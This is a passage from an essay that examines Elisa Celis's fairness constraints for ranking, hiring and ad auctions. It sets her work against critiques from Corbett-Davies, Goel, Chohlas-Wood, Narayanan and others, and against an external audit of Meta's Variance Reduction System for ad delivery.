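Keswani and Celis also question how researchers measure the accuracy lost by meeting a fairness metric. If the data misrepresent a group, testing a classifier on the same data will also mismeasure its accuracy, so a low score need not mean the classifier is inaccurate. This argument is stronger for data such as managers' ratings, which may understate women's ability, than for the Adult data. The Adult data record what people earned, so a wrong prediction of someone's income is wrong whatever the reason for the pay gap.

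Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, model implicit bias mathematically. Each candidate has a true value, but evaluators see only a fraction β of it if the candidate belongs to a disadvantaged group. For a candidate in several such groups, the model multiplies the fractions together.

Suppose there are two places, and the men are truly worth 10 and 8 and the women 9 and 7. Setting β = 0.5 halves the women's scores to 4.5 and 3.5, so both places go to the men, for a total true value of 18. If at least one place must go to a woman, the total is 19, the best possible. Now suppose the women are truly worth 7 and 5 and are scored correctly. The same rule then reduces the total from 18 to 17.

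This argument for constraints differs from the one in the earlier ranking paper, which treated the scores as correct and fairness as a separate goal. Here the constraint helps the employer get what it originally wanted.

Celis and her coauthors first prove that, for any set of true values, some set of minimum numbers for each group leads to the best ranking, however strong the bias. But the right minimums depend on the true values, which nobody knows. They therefore assume that there are two separate groups, each at least as large as the number of places, that the true values in both come from the same uniform distribution, and that the importance of a position falls gradually down the ranking. Under these assumptions, it is nearly optimal to require that, at every point in the ranking, the group facing bias fills at least as large a share of the places so far as its share of all candidates.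 The shortfall shrinks as the ranking gets longer, and the user can apply this rule without knowing the strength of the bias, β.

For example, an employer might choose 100 people from 500 men and 500 women whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the women's scores are halved, no woman scores above 0.5, so the employer picks the 100 best men, whose average true value is about 0.90. If half of the places must go to women, the average rises to about 0.95, the same as with unbiased scores.

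The argument depends mainly on the assumption that talent is distributed equally in both groups. If it is, the best 100 people will include about 50 women, so a rule that requires 50 women is very unlikely to make the selection worse.

To test the case where the groups' distributions differ, Celis and her coauthors used scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, on which men averaged 30.8 points and women 21.2. They treated the scores as true values, added bias against women and simulated choosing 100 of 1,000 candidates. Requiring a minimum share of women, up to their share of the candidates, increased the true value of the ranking. With no bias, the constraints did little harm unless they were very strict. This is a good practical argument for a moderate minimum, because an employer who wrongly suspects bias may lose little.

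A second simulation assumed that the exam itself understates women's ability, by an amount chosen to make the two averages equal. Setting a minimum share of women between 11% and 19.4% then raised the average true value of those admitted, with the largest gain at 15%. The authors concede that if the scores are accurate, any scheme that admits more women lowers this average. They defend their assumption by citing research that disadvantaged students do worse on standardised tests than others of equal potential, but the simulation does not test the assumption.

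### Can a constraint reduce the bias itself?

A constraint might also reduce bias in the people who do the scoring. Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias*, study a rule that the National Football League introduced in 2003 for hiring head coaches. It requires at least one candidate from an underrepresented group on every shortlist. In their model, a panel corrects its bias by seeing the true value of the people it shortlists, so it learns nothing about the group if it never shortlists any of its members.

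With *n* candidates and a shortlist of *k*, the panel's bias falls at a rate of roughly 1/*n* without the rule and roughly 1/*k* with it. For a shortlist of five from 500 candidates, the bias falls about a hundred times faster with the rule. This result depends partly on the model's assumption that candidates from the group never turn out worse than the panel expected, which means the panel's bias can only shrink.

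Celis and her co-authors also ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants repeatedly chose among tiles of two colours, and the values displayed for one colour were too low. They had an incentive to pick the tiles with the highest true values, which they saw after each round. Those who had to include the undervalued colour went on to choose significantly more of it than the rule required, without losing much value. This shows that people can learn to correct a consistent error when they get exact and immediate feedback. Employers rarely get such feedback, and prejudice about people may be harder to correct than a misleading number on a tile.

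Constraints can also help when several biased judges each rank the candidates. Boehmer, Celis and colleagues prove in *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias* (2023) that the benefit depends on the formula that combines the rankings. The number of rankings needed to get close to the best selection grows exponentially with some formulas and much more slowly with others. An organisation could therefore add a sensible constraint and still gain little because of the formula it uses.

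The bias model is open to challenge. It multiplies everyone's value in a group by the same fraction, which preserves the order within that group, so the panel can still identify the best woman. Real evaluators may misjudge that order too. The Rooney Rule paper mentions a rival model that supports constraints without assuming a uniform penalty. In that model, the disadvantaged group's scores are noisier instead of uniformly lower, and a certain family of constraints always improves the selection.

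The assumption of equal talent is harder to replace. In Celis's 2025 model of competition for places, the group that expects to gain less from a place makes less effort, even though both groups start with equal ability. If effort affects how well people later do the job, the groups' true values will differ by the time an employer sees them. Requiring proportional numbers from each group could then lower the quality of the selection, even though the original inequality was unjust.

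## Do the constraints help the people they are meant to protect?

The drawbacks discussed so far mostly affect whoever runs the algorithm. But Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* that requiring equal rates of positive decisions or equal error rates often worsens outcomes for the marginalised groups it is meant to protect, and can leave every group worse off.

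### Loans, bail and medical tests

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. It correctly judges that 60 people in group A and 40 in group B are likely to repay, and without a constraint it would lend to exactly those 100.

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Likely repayers refused | Likely defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal rates, by approving more of B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
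| Equal rates, by approving fewer of A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 80% ratio, by approving more of B | 60 | 48 | 0 | 8 |
| 80% ratio, by approving fewer of A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

Approving more applicants from group B can cost the lender money and ruin the credit of those who default, while approving fewer from group A does nothing for group B. Celis's classifier chooses between these options by accuracy alone, so it may well pick one that helps nobody.

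Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, recommend a single cut-off instead. The lender estimates each person's risk as accurately as it can, using group membership if that helps, and treats people with the same risk alike. If the groups differ in risk, their approval rates and error rates will usually differ too. The objection covers every rate calculated from a table of decisions and outcomes, including the false discovery rate. In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) show that fairness constraints typically produce "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that another feasible policy would be better under every preference in a given family, such as all those favouring both well-prepared students and a diverse student body.

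Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give a medical example based on survey data from 18,000 Americans. Screening for diabetes is worthwhile for people whose risk is above about 1.5%, a group that includes 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To equalise the rates, doctors could screen the riskiest 85% of each group. They would then skip Asian patients with risks of up to about 2.5% and screen white patients with risks as low as 1%. Some people in both groups would be worse off, and because there is no shortage of tests, skipping one patient would not free a test that another needed.

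Among the settings Celis writes about, this objection applies most strongly to loans and bail. The consequences of releasing or detaining a defendant depend on that person's actual risk, and a judge may have to detain people who pose little danger to keep rates equal. But Celis agrees with these critics that hiding the protected attribute can do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that risk scores that ignore gender overstate the danger from women, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records.

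The objection is much weaker for image search, because the person in a photograph of a chief executive gains or loses little from its rank and runs no risk comparable to defaulting on a loan. The case for showing more women rests on the effect on viewers. Celis and her colleagues designed their limits on personalised news feeds to affect the audience too, by reducing polarisation.

Hiring falls in between, because the number of places is usually fixed, so choosing one person means turning down another. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a similar case, in which a city has $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss their hearings. Half of the 10,000 people with court dates are Black, and they live farther away on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to maximise attendance brings 730 more people to court, with about 30% of the rides offered to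 Black residents. Offering Black residents half of the rides brings 710 more. When the researchers put a similar choice to 144 Americans, only 19% preferred the option with the highest attendance, and the most popular option matched the make-up of the population. A constraint chosen by the user is a reasonable way to act on that preference.

Someone could also defend equal rates as right in themselves, whatever the results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider this defensible, but it would be awkward for Celis because she and Keswani judge decisions by whether they help dismantle hierarchies. She therefore has to care if a constraint leaves a disadvantaged group worse off.

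Her argument from implicit bias is a better defence. If the lender's records make 20 reliable people in group B look like defaulters, approving 60 people from each group is the correct decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that biased records are a serious problem but deny that fairness constraints generally solve it. They would rather change what the model predicts. For example, because police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less distorted.

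A fairness constraint corrects biased records only if its target is close to what accurate records would show. The diabetes data support this. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses instead of blood tests underestimates everyone's risk, especially that of Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Requiring equal screening rates would be the wrong fix, because the blood tests indicate that Asian patients should be screened at a higher rate than white patients.

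### How a job ad misses women

Advertising is a useful test because Celis has proposed a method for it, economists have criticised that method, and a large company has tried something related. Each time someone opens a page, the platform auctions the advertising space. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) shows how these auctions can skew an ad's audience even if nobody intends it.

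In their example, two advertisers have $30 each and bid $1 for every user they want. One is an employer who wants to reach everybody, and the other targets only women, as a clothes shop might. Men and women visit the page in turn. The employer wins the ad space for every man, but ties with the shop for every woman and wins only half of those auctions. After 20 men and 20 women have visited, the employer has spent its $30 reaching 20 men and 10 women. If the shop bid slightly more than $1, the employer would reach no women at all until the shop's money ran out.

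Something similar happened on Facebook when Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an ad for careers in science and technology. They had designed the ad to be gender-neutral, but Facebook showed it to 20% more men than women. They found that young women are more expensive to reach because advertisers prize them as an audience.

### Shifting the bids

Celis and her co-authors let the platform limit the make-up of an ad's audience, for example by requiring that at least 45% of the people who see a job ad are women. They start from the auction that earns the platform the most without any constraint, which the economist Roger Myerson worked out in 1981. The platform converts each bid $v$ into an adjusted bid,

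$$\phi(v) = v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)},$$

where $F(v)$ is the probability that this advertiser bids $v$ or less for this type of user, and $f$ is the corresponding density. The space goes to the advertiser with the highest adjusted bid. The new method adds a fixed shift $\alpha_{ij}$ for each advertiser $i$ and user type $j$, and gives the space to the advertiser with the highest $\phi_{ij} + \alpha_{ij}$.

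Suppose the shop's adjusted bid for a certain woman is 50 cents and the employer's is 40 cents. If a shift for women adds 15 cents to the employer's adjusted bid, the employer wins with 55 cents, and the platform gives up 10 cents of expected revenue. The shift is the same for all women, so the employer can still bid more for those who are looking for work.

Celis and her coauthors prove that, among auctions that meet the limits and give advertisers no reason to misstate their bids, one that uses fixed shifts earns the most revenue. The proof assumes that bids are independent and that a higher bid always means a higher adjusted bid. The shifts come from Lagrange multipliers, much like the corrections in Celis's classifier.

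Finding the right shifts directly is a non-convex problem, so the algorithm searches over possible audiences instead. This is easier because the platform can choose at random between two auctions and get the average of their audiences and revenues. That makes the best revenue a concave function of the audience, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. For each audience it considers, the algorithm looks for the shifts that produce it. This problem is also non-convex, but the authors prove that it has no misleading local solutions.

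Celis and her coauthors tested the method on bids that advertisers placed on Yahoo's 1,000 most popular search keywords in 2002 and 2003. The data don't include users' gender, so they used pairs of keywords with overlapping advertisers to represent pairs of user types. They tested the 3,282 pairs in which the ordinary auction was clearly unbalanced. Requiring each advertiser to win both keywords equally often cost the platform less than 5% of its revenue and changed the distribution of wins among advertisers by less than 5%.

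The loss is small partly because tiny differences in bids can produce large differences in audience. Suppose one advertiser bids $1.01 for men and $0.99 for women, while another bids $1 for everyone. The first reaches only men and the second only women. If winners pay what they bid, one man and one woman together bring in $2.01. Splitting both audiences equally between the advertisers lowers that to $2.00 on average. The loss will be larger where bids for men and women differ a lot.

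The simulation shows that balance can cost the platform little if advertisers keep bidding as before. The authors leave a study of advertisers' losses and a field test for future work. They also note that the model doesn't account for campaigns starting and finishing at different times, and that the number of constraints can grow exponentially when groups overlap. An advertiser could also satisfy the limits while running an ad designed to appeal only to men.

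### When advertisers can leave

Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier (2022), in *Parity in Markets*, list the auction paper among several that test an algorithm but don't analyze who wins and loses once the market adjusts. Two of the three critics worked at Meta, which owns Facebook and has a stake in the subject, but anyone can check their argument.

In their main example, four advertisers with $1 each compete for the attention of two people, one from each group. Two of the advertisers, who can be thought of as employers, are under a parity constraint. The first employer values one person's full attention at $1.50 and the other's at $0.40, and the second employer reverses these values. The other two advertisers value one person at $5 and the other at $2, also with the values reversed between them. Without the constraint, each person's attention costs $1.50 and job ads get a third of it.

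Now each employer has to buy equal amounts of both people's attention. The full attention of both is worth $1.90 to an employer but costs $2, even after prices fall to $1 per person. Both employers therefore leave the market. Parity is perfect because nobody sees any job ads, and the other advertisers pay less than before.

The researchers constructed this example to show what can happen, so it isn't evidence of how often it happens. But it exposes a gap in the auction paper, which sets limits on each group's share of an ad's audience but not on the audience's size. An ad that reaches ten men and ten women satisfies the limits as well as one that reaches a thousand of each. The theorem on the algorithm's speed also assumes that every advertiser wins some users of every type, so it doesn't cover the case in which employers leave.

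Peysakhovich and his co-authors also study a minimum on a protected group's total exposure to certain ads, which the platform can meet by subsidising advertisers. They prove that no other outcome could then increase this exposure, or benefit any advertiser or the platform, without making one of the others worse off. Some of the subsidised advertisers can still lose, because competition for other users increases. This minimum is also a constraint, similar to the minimum numbers in Celis's ranking work, so the criticism applies more to equal shares in a market than to constraints in general.

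### What happened at Meta

In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. It built the Variance Reduction System, which is not Celis's method. The system repeatedly compares the people who have seen an ad with those who could have seen it, and a machine-learning model raises or lowers bids to bring the two groups closer together. If women should receive 50% of an ad's impressions but receive 60%, the "variance" is 10%. Among ads shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a variance of 10% or less for gender, and 81% must for estimated race.

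Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads on a budget of $20 each. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches on Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. In all 18 tests of race, the racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate Meta's target from the average result of the ads with the system on, which makes the system look somewhat more accurate, but the improvement was too consistent for this to explain all of it.

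The system also reduced the number of people who saw an ad by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. For a hair-product ad that would normally go mainly to Black women, both groups in the comparison lost exposure in four of six tests, which is levelling down, as in the loan example. Each pair used two different audiences to stop the ads competing with each other, so other advertisers may account for some of the difference in any one test.

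The terms of the settlement allow worse results than these. They count impressions instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would qualify as perfect equality. They also give large and small ads equal weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions, so Meta could leave most impressions uncorrected and still meet the target for race. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta does this.

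Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it seemed to have much less effect on them. The audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit ad.

Some of the loss was avoidable. When the researchers divided the $20 equally between four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they nearly always reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. Celis and her co-authors had mentioned separate campaigns as a way for advertisers to avoid accidental discrimination, but noted that platforms often reject them for fear that advertisers will use them to discriminate deliberately. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget on the advertiser's behalf. They also propose a constraint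 that the system must not reduce the total number of impressions.

The audit is the best evidence here of what a limit on an ad's audience does in practice. Meta met its target, but advertisers paid for it and fewer people saw the ads. Celis's auction paper measures the cost as revenue lost by the platform, but the settlement doesn't require the platform to bear that cost.

### Diagnostics or constraints?

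Other critics object to using fairness metrics as constraints at all. In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan treat the metrics as "at best diagnostics", which may help people notice discrimination in the wider system but should never become constraints. (Hardt also co-wrote the study of post-processing, whose software enforces such constraints.) In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan goes further. He thinks one should judge the institution that makes the decisions, including its staff, its procedures and the people it decides about, because an algorithm's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to those people.

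Narayanan's main example is hiring software. Some products score applicants on a video interview with no interviewer, or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether the scores predict job performance. When journalists tested one video tool, it gave the same applicant a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf.

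A program that picked applicants at random would, on average, select men and women at equal rates, so it would satisfy statistical parity but be useless. Narayanan argues that it would also do harm, because applicants would have to perform for a machine to get a job. Employers use these tools mostly for low-paid work in shops and call centres, which no fairness metric for a single system would reflect. He calls fixing the algorithm "a bandage for a bandage", since the software already covers up companies' inability to choose people well. He admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform.

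Narayanan also doubts that institutions can state their values in advance. He cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials discover their priorities only by choosing between specific policies. This is a problem for Celis because users must set the constraints before running her algorithms. But a user can run an algorithm at several settings and compare the results before choosing one, much as the respondents in the court survey chose from a chart of options.

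Celis does not seem to have replied directly to any of these critics, but she concedes much of Narayanan's case when she calls for "systems of justice" in her TEDx talk, when she doubts predictive policing, and in her 2025 work on competition for places, where she looks beyond the selection algorithm for a remedy. Shelton (2019), in *Elisa Celis and the fight for fairness in artificial intelligence*, reports that her Yale course on data science ethics begins with normative ethics and covers the whole process, from collecting data to the effects on people.

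Celis and Narayanan still disagree about what to do with a system that stays in use. Suppose an employer finds that its software selects women at a fifth of the rate it selects men. Narayanan treats the figure as a reason to ask whether the software predicts anything useful and whether the company should recruit differently. Celis's method also lets the employer set a minimum for women in the software straight away, so the next shortlist includes more women while the company looks for the cause.
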